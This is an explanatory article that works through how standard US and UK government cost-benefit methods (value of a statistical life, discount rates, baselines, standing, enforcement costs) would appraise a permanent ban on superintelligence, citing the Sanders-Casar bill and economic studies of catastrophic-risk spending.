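# What standard government cost-benefit analysis says about permanently banning superintelligence

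## The question and the rules of government cost-benefit analysis

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some scientists and campaigners want governments to forbid anyone from ever building it, mainly because they fear it could kill everyone. Others expect it to make people much richer and let them live much longer, and think a ban would lose those benefits. A permanent ban, unlike a pause, has no end date and no condition for lifting it.

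Governments use cost-benefit analysis to judge rules that would save lives but sacrifice something else people value, such as rules on crash barriers, drinking water and power-station chimneys. What would a finance ministry or safety regulator find if it appraised a permanent ban on superintelligence the same way? No government is known to have published such an appraisal, so the answer has to come from official rules, published estimates and some worked examples with invented numbers.

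### How an appraisal works

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's effects in money, measured against a baseline of what would happen without the policy, to see whether gains exceed losses. For example, a hypothetical rule might require crash barriers that cost $350 million to install and would prevent two deaths a year for twenty years at current crash rates. If automatic braking in new cars were going to halve those crashes anyway, the barriers would prevent only one death a year. Setting the baseline for roads is a matter of forecasting traffic, but much of the argument about AI is over the baseline itself.

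The money values come from willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get a benefit or avoid a risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the logic in a public explainer, *Mortality Risk Valuation*. If total benefits exceed total costs, the people who gain could in principle compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. They don't have to, so a policy can pass this test and still leave millions of people worse off. EPA concedes that the test doesn't account for how gains and losses are distributed among people.

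Standing determines whose gains and losses a cost-benefit analysis counts. American regulators follow Circular A-4, guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, notes that the 2003 version has analysts focus on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Cordes, an economist who peer-reviewed a later draft for OMB, suggests that analysts could count a dollar of benefit abroad at whatever Americans would pay for it, since Americans care somewhat about foreigners. That amount is probably less than a dollar.

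Cost-benefit analysis informs a decision but does not determine it. Executive Order 12866 requires a formal analysis for rules with an economic impact of $100 million or more, but among federal environmental statutes only the Safe Drinking Water Act explicitly calls for one. The air-quality provisions of the Clean Air Act prohibit it. A legislature could ban superintelligence without doing a cost-benefit analysis, or despite an unfavorable one.

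### The value of a statistical life

To compare the two deaths a year with the $350 million, the analyst needs a money value for a prevented death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Removing it prevents one death on average. The group would pay 10,000 × $1,000, or $10 million, and that total is the value of a statistical life (VSL): what a group would pay in total for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. The same figure drops out for a single person, by dividing the payment by the risk it removes:

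VSL = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

The name misleads people, and EPA has proposed replacing it. Each person in the example paid for a small reduction in their own risk of death, at $10 per one-in-a-million chance, and nobody put a price on a life. EPA says that the figure does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and that its rules typically change yearly risks by at most 1 in 1,000. The risks of human extinction discussed in the AI debate are often far higher, so applying the figure to them needs a separate justification.

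Economists get most of their evidence from wages. They compare workers with similar schooling and experience whose jobs have different death rates, and estimate how much extra pay goes with the extra risk. If an additional 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death goes with $1,000 more in yearly wages, the implied VSL is again $10 million. This method has well-known weaknesses: dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways, workers may misjudge the danger, and the people who take such jobs may mind risk less than most. Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly what they would pay for a given reduction in risk, but the answers are hypothetical and most people handle tiny probabilities badly. A third source of evidence is what people spend on smoke detectors and optional car safety features. EPA's standing figure is based on 26 studies, 21 of wages and five using surveys.

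The agencies' current official figures for the value of a statistical life (VSL) are similar. The Department of Transportation (DOT) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, in the table accompanying its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) figure as $14.1 million for risks in 2026. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. Adjusting for consumer price inflation alone brings that close to $12 million today. EPA analysts apply the same figure regardless of the age or income of the people at risk.

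The closeness of these estimates makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. HHS's low and high estimates for 2026 are $6.6 million and $21.5 million. Its central figure began as the $9.0 million midpoint of a literature review in 2013 dollars, and adjustments for inflation and real earnings have raised it by about 55%. HHS also assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, so it grows 1.117% a year, to $15.6 million by 2035. That assumption does little harm when earnings grow by 1% a year, but nobody calibrated it for an economy that superintelligence had made ten times richer.

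When a policy lengthens lives by a stretch of time, analysts use a value per life-year, which is the VSL spread over the years a person can expect to live. Kearsley uses a 40-year-old, the average age in the underlying studies, who can expect to live another 40.7 years. Later years count for less than earlier ones (the next part explains why), and discounting them at 3% a year reduces the 40.7 years to 23.1. Dividing the $14.1 million VSL by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per life-year. At 7%, the 40.7 years shrink to 13.7 and the value rises to $1,030,000, because analysts are spreading the same VSL over fewer effective years.

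### Whether agencies still price deaths

In January 2026, in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) for a rule on gas-turbine emissions, EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It said earlier point estimates had conveyed more certainty than the science allowed. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, describe the change as an end to counting health benefits in general, but the passages they quote from EPA cover only those two pollutants. Even so, cutting those two has supplied most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for decades. In a statement printed by Planet Detroit, EPA said that not monetizing "DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health.

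The best point in Hubbell and Krupnick's rebuttal is that costs are uncertain too. The turbine analysis has six lines on that uncertainty and still gives cost figures. If EPA's new practice were applied to superintelligence, an analyst could put a dollar figure on the compliance costs of a ban but describe the deaths it might prevent only in words, which would decide the question by leaving the benefits out of the calculation.

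Other agencies have kept the VSL. DOT and HHS both have current values. The Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 VSL guidance in February 2026 and returned to its previous method, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). The dispute there was over which value to use, since economists had objected to the Commission's earlier proposal to double the adult figure for children.

### Discounting

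The barriers cost money now and save lives over twenty years. Governments mark down future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage, the social discount rate, before adding them up. At 3%, a benefit of $1 million due in fifty years is worth

$1,000,000 ÷ 1.03⁵⁰ ≈ $228,000

today. At 7% it is worth about $34,000.

Analysts discount future costs and benefits for two reasons. The first is that people generally prefer a good thing sooner, and the interest they accept on their savings gives a rough measure of how strongly. The second is that a dollar a rule takes out of private investment would have earned a return, so a rule that returns less than this leaves the country poorer than if the dollar had stayed invested. The two reasons point to different rates, since investments tend to earn more than savers demand. Under the 2003 Circular, analysts use both a 3% rate, based on the first reason,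 and a 7% rate, based on the second.

Net present value is the discounted benefits minus the discounted costs. With B for benefits, C for costs, r for the discount rate and t for the year:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Preventing two deaths a year, at DOT's $14.2 million each, is worth $28.4 million a year. Over twenty years, holding the VSL constant, that comes to about $423 million in present value at a 3% discount rate and $301 million at 7%. The barriers cost $350 million, so they pass by $73 million at 3% and fail by $49 million at 7%, with only the discount rate changed.

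An analyst who does not know one of the inputs can solve for the value at which two options have equal net benefits. For superintelligence, the obvious unknown is the probability that it kills everyone. The break-even risk is the level of that probability at which permanently banning superintelligence and building it have equal net benefits. Under these rules, someone who thinks the true probability is higher should favour the ban.

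### American discount rates since 2003

OMB's first guidelines used a discount rate of 10%. OMB lowered it to 7% in 1992 and added a second rate of 3% in the 2003 Circular, which it then did not revise for twenty years. In April 2023 it proposed a default rate of 1.7%, but the final version that November set the rate at 2% (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). According to Bergeson and Hutton (2023), in *OIRA Issues Final Revisions to Circular A-4 to Improve Regulatory Analysis*, OMB calculated the new rate with almost the same method as the old 3%, using newer data. OMB also dropped the 7% rate and added a schedule of declining rates for distant effects, which falls in steps from 2.0% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172.

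One argument for a falling schedule of discount rates rests on uncertainty about the right rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. For a benefit one year away, averaging the two discounted values gives about the same result as using a rate of 4%. For a benefit 200 years away, nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case, and the equivalent single rate is about 1.35%. The further away the benefit, the closer the equivalent rate gets to 1%. Cordes accepts that the literature gives this argument some support, but warns that the exact steps in the schedule depend heavily on the assumed spread of possible rates.

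The 2023 version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but early in 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. EDGI, a group that tracks edits to federal websites, reported in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that in September 2025 EPA was telling users of one of its air-pollution tools to enter 3% and 7% by hand, because the software still defaulted to 2%. Critics of the reversal argue that the law requires peer review for this kind of guidance, and EDGI reported that nearly ten months after the order, OMB had not sought any.

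The 2003 rules were still in use in March 2026, when HHS issued its new values using discount rates of 3% and 7% and citing the 2003 Circular. That same month, OMB published lower rates, from 1.1% to 2.0% after inflation, in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026). These rates are not a return to the 2023 approach, because they belong to a different circular and are used for lease-or-buy decisions and cost-effectiveness studies. The covering memo rules out their use in regulatory analysis.

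EDGI reports wide expert backing for a 2% discount rate. Cordes thought the Biden-era proposal of 1.7% was falsely precise, and pointed out that the Treasury yields behind it came partly from years when the central bank was deliberately holding interest rates down. He suggested 3%, with 2% as a lower alternative and 4% or 5% as an upper one. So even a reviewer who objected to the Biden-era figure wanted a default well below 7%. An appraisal of a ban under current US rules has to report the 7% result, but the 3% result deserves more attention.

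### The British alternative

The UK Treasury's manual for appraising policy, the Green Book, starts from a different place. It does not read the discount rate off market returns. It builds one from a formula that economists name after Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = time preference + (curvature of utility × growth rate)

Curvature of utility is how fast an extra pound, or an extra year of life, loses value as a person has more of it. If people are richer in future, an extra pound will mean less to them than it does to people today, and the second term, curvature times growth, accounts for this. Cordes gives the British inputs as 1.5% for time preference, 1.0 for curvature and 2.0% for growth, which makes a discount rate of 3.5%.

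The 2022 edition of the Green Book split the 1.5% further, into 0.5% for impatience and 1% for catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that some upheaval wipes out or transforms the policy's returns. Analysts usually don't need to think about that 1%, but in an appraisal of superintelligence they may count the same danger twice if they list extinction among the policy's effects and also leave an allowance for catastrophe in the discount rate.

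That edition also set a lower rate, 1.5%, for effects on health and life. The Treasury reasoned that people do not value an additional year of life less as they grow richer, so it left the growth term out of this rate. The 2003 Circular has no lower rate for health and life, and HHS discounts life-years at the same 3% and 7% as everything else.

Both British discount rates fall over time. The standard rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% to year 75, 2.5% to year 125 and 2.0% to year 200, and eventually falls to 1.0% after year 300. On that schedule, a benefit of $1 million in 200 years is worth about $6,200 today, compared with about $1,000 at a flat 3.5%. The choice of rulebook has the following effect over fifty years.

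| Rule | Yearly rate | Value today of $1 million due in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| US 2003 Circular, higher rate | 7% | $34,000 |
| UK, standard (2022 edition) | 3.5%, then 3.0% after year 30 | $197,000 |
| US 2003 Circular, lower rate | 3% | $228,000 |
| US 2023 Circular (revoked) | 2% | $372,000 |
| UK, health and life (2022 edition) | 1.5%, then 1.29% after year 30 | $495,000 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than fourteen. For a policy that would mainly affect how long people live several decades from now, the choice between the US government's 7% discount rate and the UK government's rate for health effects could matter as much as any forecast about AI.

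### People who do not exist yet

Discounting determines how much weight a later effect gets, but not whether the interests of people who will exist only if humanity survives should count at all. Philosophers disagree about that.

The present-people view, which philosophers would class as person-affecting, counts only the interests of people alive now. On this view, extinction is terrible because of what some eight billion living people would lose, and the generations that would never be born add nothing to the loss.

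Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, including whether future people exist at all, matter greatly to what we should do now. Most longtermists therefore count the loss of all future lives as part of the harm of extinction, and those lives could outnumber the people alive today many times over.

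## Defining the ban, the alternative to it and whose interests count

Before entering any numbers, an analyst has to specify what the ban forbids and for how long, forecast the world with and without it, and decide whose interests count. These choices can determine the result.

### What the ban would forbid, and for how long

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It combines a permanent prohibition on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

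The bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that doesn't far exceed the best humans. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, any that someone could easily modify to do so, and any able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Stan describes the introduced text slightly more narrowly, as covering systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks. Either version would forbid AI only a little better than people at most work, and such AI might deliver much of the benefit people expect from superintelligence. Appraising this bill therefore means counting more forgone benefits than appraising a ban only on AI that far exceeds the best humans.

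A list of "precursor" traits widens the bill further. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, objects that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six listed traits. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors wrote in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading labs have already built.

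The wording supports that reading, though a regulator could take "automate" to mean automating all of AI research rather than parts of it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. If Schlangen is right, the costs would start on the day the law takes effect, because people would lose systems they already use. Schlangen also points out that the criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That would give companies reason to avoid anything close to the legal limit, and the loss of any harmless products they dropped would also be a cost of the ban.

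The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. By November, Casar was already discussing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only AI that builds better AI.

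Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants an AI agency and is open to a pause lasting years, but he opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls a permanent, unilateral ban too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind." He prefers the physicist Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them.

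Marcus has a good point about permanence in cost-benefit terms, because a permanent ban gives up the gains from superintelligence even if researchers later find a safe way to build it. A conditional ban would allow those gains, so it should score at least as well if the condition works as intended. But the authority could certify a lethal system by mistake or under pressure. Marcus himself complains that the bill is naive about how hard it is to measure what AI can do, and Aguirre's test would depend on the same measurements.

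Several well-known calls for a ban are conditional. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition until there is both widespread public consent and scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed it along with more than 800 other prominent figures, states those terms in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states to ban it globally. An analyst who counts the full cost of giving up superintelligence forever is therefore appraising a different policy from the one the Statement's signatories proposed.

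Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closer to proposing a permanent ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call for a global treaty of unlimited duration covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. But Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

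Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a ban without giving an end date or a condition for lifting it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. He argues at greater length in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no technical method in sight would keep humans in control of AI far more capable than they are, and that research on control is falling behind. Even if one scientist found a method, he adds, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. That is a reason to want an international prohibition, but it does not show that the prohibition should continue once there is a reliable method that everyone could be made to use.

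Even a ban written as permanent might not last, because no Congress can stop a later one from repealing a law. An analyst can appraise the ban as written or guess how long it would last. Treating it as permanent gives the largest forgone gains, and supporters of a truly permanent ban have to defend that version.

### What would happen without the ban

The baseline needs a date for the arrival of superintelligence, but people disagree about whether it will arrive. *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* (Teige, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects automated AI researchers to surpass leading unaided human teams during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Miotti (2025) wrote in *The AI Ban We Need* that many experts expected superintelligence within five years. By contrast, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti,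 is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist."

A worked example with invented numbers shows what the date does. Suppose that superintelligence, on the day it arrives, brings an expected loss of $60 trillion from the chance of catastrophe and an expected gain of $40 trillion from the chance that it goes well. Suppose also that enforcing the ban costs $1 trillion in present value. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in T years and the discount rate is r, then

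net benefit of the ban = ($60 trillion − $40 trillion) ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ − $1 trillion

At a 3% discount rate, the present values are as follows.

| Arrival without a ban | Harm avoided | Gains given up | Enforcement | Net benefit of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | $51.8 trillion | $34.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $16.3 trillion |
| In 50 years | $13.7 trillion | $9.1 trillion | $1 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
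| In 100 years | $3.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $1 trillion | about zero |
| Never | $0 | $0 | $1 trillion | −$1 trillion |

If superintelligence would arrive later without a ban, its harm and gains both shrink by the same factor. If it would never arrive, a ban saves no one and gives up nothing, so its only cost appears to be enforcement.

Mixing the rows distorts the result. An analyst who counts the harm as if superintelligence were five years away, but leaves out the gains as if it will never arrive, gets a net benefit of $50.8 trillion from the ban instead of $16.3 trillion. An opponent who dismisses the danger because superintelligence will never exist, but still counts the wealth it would create, gets a net loss of $35.5 trillion from the same ban. An analyst who is unsure of the date should weight the rows by their probability, using the same weights for the harm and the gains. The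 2003 Circular also tells analysts to consider alternative baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice would make a large difference.

Other policies belong in the baseline too. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors want governments to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments would otherwise adopt such a plan and it would halve the risk, analysts could count only the removal of the remaining half as a benefit of the ban, just as automatic braking reduces the benefit they can count for the crash barriers.

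The analysis also has to include a forecast of the world under a ban, which would not be safe. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, and he expects other powerful technologies to raise the risk of a global catastrophe. Both points are fair, but the deaths count against a ban only if superintelligence would have prevented them and nothing else would have.

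Ordinary medicine will prevent some deaths even under a ban. In one of Bostrom's more modest scenarios, superintelligence raises the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60. If ordinary progress would add five of those years anyway, the average person would lose fifteen years to the ban rather than twenty. The economy would also keep growing without superintelligence, so only the extra growth should count as a loss.

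How much progress continues also depends on which AI stays legal. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes the Sanders-Casar bill because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. ITIF (2026) calls banning such advances "a profound mistake". UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* argues that AI has already helped to diagnose disease and accelerate discovery without being superintelligent. Both claims can be true. An analyst could identify the least capable AI that would deliver each expected benefit, and count losing that benefit as a cost of the ban only if the ban forbids that AI. A narrow AI tool that designs drugs would stay legal under a strict ban on superintelligence. A general research assistant as good as a human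 scientist might also stay legal under that ban but be forbidden by the Sanders-Casar wording.

### Whose gains and losses count

American practice on counting effects abroad has shifted with the party in power. The 2003 Circular focused on domestic effects, and the 2023 version, since revoked, gave analysts more room to count foreign ones. The best-known dispute was over the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide, while the first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States, which reduced the estimate to roughly a seventh at the same discount rate.

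The domestic rule leaves out most of the effects of a global ban. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if AI killed everyone, the main count would exclude about 96% of the deaths. It would also exclude foreigners' gains from superintelligence, so the rule doesn't automatically favor building it. If Americans stood to receive 4% of the gains and suffer 4% of the losses, a domestic count and a global count would give the same break-even risk, before enforcement costs.

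The host country's share of the gains is unlikely to match its share of the losses. Suppose an AI project would bring its host an expected gain of $2 trillion and impose an expected loss of $10 trillion on the world, of which $0.4 trillion falls on the host's own citizens. The project has an expected net gain of $1.6 trillion if the analysis counts only the host's citizens, but an expected net loss of $8 trillion if it counts everyone, assuming that nobody abroad gains. If every country able to build superintelligence counted only its own citizens, they could all approve projects that together left all of them worse off.

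Rivalry between countries also makes the domestic and global counts differ. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," Roll Call reported. In a domestic count, profits that American firms take from Chinese competitors are a gain, but in a global count the Chinese losses cancel them, leaving only what the technology adds to the world as a whole.

Counting only effects on Americans is less of a problem if the ban is part of a treaty. When China enforces a ban on its own companies, Americans become safer, and American analysts can count that benefit in full. They can also add whatever Americans would pay to protect foreigners, as Cordes suggests. A ban that binds only American companies is harder to justify regardless of whose interests are counted, because Americans would give up the gains and still face the danger from projects abroad. Casar acknowledged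 that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the US government seek such an agreement.

Standing is limited in time as well as in space. Ordinary appraisals count some people who are not born yet. In their twentieth year, for example, the crash barriers would save teenage drivers born after installation. Those drivers would exist with or without the barriers, so counting them causes no difficulty. The standard rules were not written for people who would exist only if humanity survives. Bostrom takes the present-people view and leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside the possibility that AI systems could have interests of their own, which no government appraisal counts either.

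### What enforcement would cost

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the new department would monitor advanced AI systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Miotti expects an international ban to be enforceable because AI depends on a few firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC needs, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. The largest data centers use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. Neither Miotti nor the bill's sponsors estimate what the monitoring would cost.

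A permanent ban needs permanent enforcement, so its cost is an endless stream of payments. If the cost starts at E a year and grows by a fraction g each year, its present value is

E ÷ (r − g)

provided that g is smaller than the discount rate r. Suppose enforcement costs $10 billion a year, roughly ten times the budget of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If that cost never grows, its present value is $333 billion at 3% and $143 billion at 7%. If it grows by 2% a year, the figures are $1 trillion, as in the table above, and $200 billion. If it grows as fast as the discount rate or faster, the total has no limit.

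There is a serious possibility that this cost would grow. Miotti himself warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. That is a reason to act quickly, as he argues, but it also suggests that a ban would get harder to enforce over time, and that assuming a flat yearly cost would make the ban look better than it is.

An appraisal would normally include the department's budget, companies' spending on compliance, and the cost of courts and prisons. It would leave out fines, which move money from a company to the government without using up resources. If a ban made data centers useless, the loss would be the value of what they would have produced, since the money already spent on them is gone either way. The analyst has already counted that value among the forgone gains. Adding the fall in AI companies' share prices would count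 much of the same loss again.

Appraisals rarely put a value on the risk of war, but an appraisal of a global ban might need to. Miotti proposes that countries respond to violators with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Yudkowsky has argued that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. If enforcement added a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a war that killed a million Americans, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. At DOT's value, those deaths would be worth $14.2 billion, more than the $10 billion enforcement budget in the example. A ban might also prevent wars, if countries would otherwise fight over who gets superintelligence first, and the analyst would have to subtract those expected deaths, valued the same way.

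## Valuing the deaths a ban might prevent

The main benefit of a ban would be a lower chance of dying in a catastrophe that superintelligence causes. To put a money value on it, an analyst multiplies the cut in risk by the number of people it protects and by the VSL, then discounts the result:

benefit = Δp × k × N × VSL ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Δp is the cut in the probability of a catastrophe, k is the share of citizens the catastrophe would kill, N is the population, r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the catastrophe would have happened.

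Suppose a ban lowers the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. Extinction would kill everyone, so k is 1, and with 330 million Americans the ban prevents 3.3 million American deaths on average. Using DOT's 2021 value of $11.8 million per death, preventing them is worth about $39 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year. If extinction would otherwise happen ten years from now, the present value is about $20 trillion at a 7% discount rate and $29 trillion at 3%. Using DOT's current VSL of $14.2 million would raise each figure by a fifth.

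Agencies have standard values for the VSL and the discount rate, but nobody has one for Δp. Δp is the amount by which a ban would reduce the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, and it is easy to confuse with that probability itself. Suppose companies would otherwise build a superintelligence with a 5% chance of causing extinction, and there is a one-in-five chance that someone builds it despite the ban. Then a 1% risk remains, and the ban cuts the risk by four percentage points. If illegal projects were twice as dangerous as legal ones, a 2% risk would remain and the cut would be three points.

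### What a small cut in the risk is worth

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take the same steps to assess whether the US government should fund a more conventional policy, a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so if a catastrophe happens before then and everyone is equally exposed, an American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9.

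Shulman and Thornley assume that the package cuts the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of DOT's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount at 7% as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. They put the package's cost at less than $400 billion and treat all of it as paid at the start.

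Most of those choices make the package look worse than it is in the paper's judgment. The paper gives 0.5 points as a more likely cut in risk, and it also reports a result with DOT's main VSL and a lower discount rate.

| | Cautious case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| VSL | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
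| Present value of American lives saved | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Cost | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Benefits ÷ costs | 1.6 | over 20 |

The result does not depend on valuing future generations. About 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit in the cautious case is $517 billion, still more than the cost.

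The result depends more on the value of a life. Some health analysts use a threshold of $100,000 for a year of healthy life, far below the $611,000 that HHS uses at a 3% discount rate. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 a year the benefit would be about $412 billion, so the package would barely pass. At an older threshold of $50,000 the package would fail, although they believe many of its measures would still be worth funding.

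The weakest step is the 0.1-point cut. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match the available evidence about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a reasonable guess, but no study supports it. They put the total risk from the three dangers at about 1.85% for the decade, so the package would remove about a twentieth of the risk in the cautious case and more than a quarter in the optimistic case. The latter is a lot to expect from a program that consists largely of vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring.

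Shulman and Thornley itemize roughly $320 billion of spending in their package, of which about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. It would fund research on how to make AI systems do what people intend, how they work and what rules should govern them, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

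The calculation leaves out two benefits that a ban would also have. Measures against a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people also make smaller disasters less likely, and they protect foreigners as well as Americans. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the United States would lose more than it gained if it paid for the measure alone, but the measure would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Economists call this kind of protection a global public good because countries benefit whether or not they pay for it. Partly for that reason, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh expects governments to underinvest in reducing extinction risk, as he said in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026).

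### How much of national income to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) looks for the best amount to spend instead of testing one package. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans responded to a mortality risk of about 0.3% by reducing economic activity, which lowered GDP by about 4%. Jones acknowledges that nobody established that 4% was the right amount, but many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as Covid-19. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

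How much of that a country should actually spend depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's model, people keep spending on safety until the next dollar of risk reduction is worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption. At that point

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk. The three factors on the right are:

- η, the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%
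- δ, the extinction risk
- V, the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption

Dividing a $10 million value of life by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person gives a V of about 180. Jones thinks η is at least 0.01. Multiplying V by an η of 0.01 and a 1% risk gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

His full model gives a much higher answer because it makes more optimistic assumptions about how much spending can reduce the risk. In the baseline, there is a one-time, 1% risk that AI kills everyone ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, roughly five times the share that the United States spends on its military. This would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.67%.

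Halving either the initial risk or the value of life lowers the best share to 8.3%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the share is 5.9%. If the spending is more effective than in the baseline, the share also falls, to 12.5%, because people get most of the available safety for less money.

Jones discounts by about 1% a year, which is less than the official American rates of 3% and 7%. Using those rates in his baseline equation, with everything else the same, lowers the result to about 13.7% and 9.6% of GDP, respectively. The higher rates do not overturn the conclusion when the danger is only ten years away.

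To allow for uncertainty about the inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing them at random from set ranges. He let the extinction risk vary from 0% to 2% and the removable share from none to all. On average the best share was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, and exactly zero in 33.1%. The zeros come from cases where the danger is small, spending does little about it, or both. Spending nothing is best when

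ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, in years of income. In the baseline, W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would fall to 0.3, and even the first dollar would be better spent on something else.

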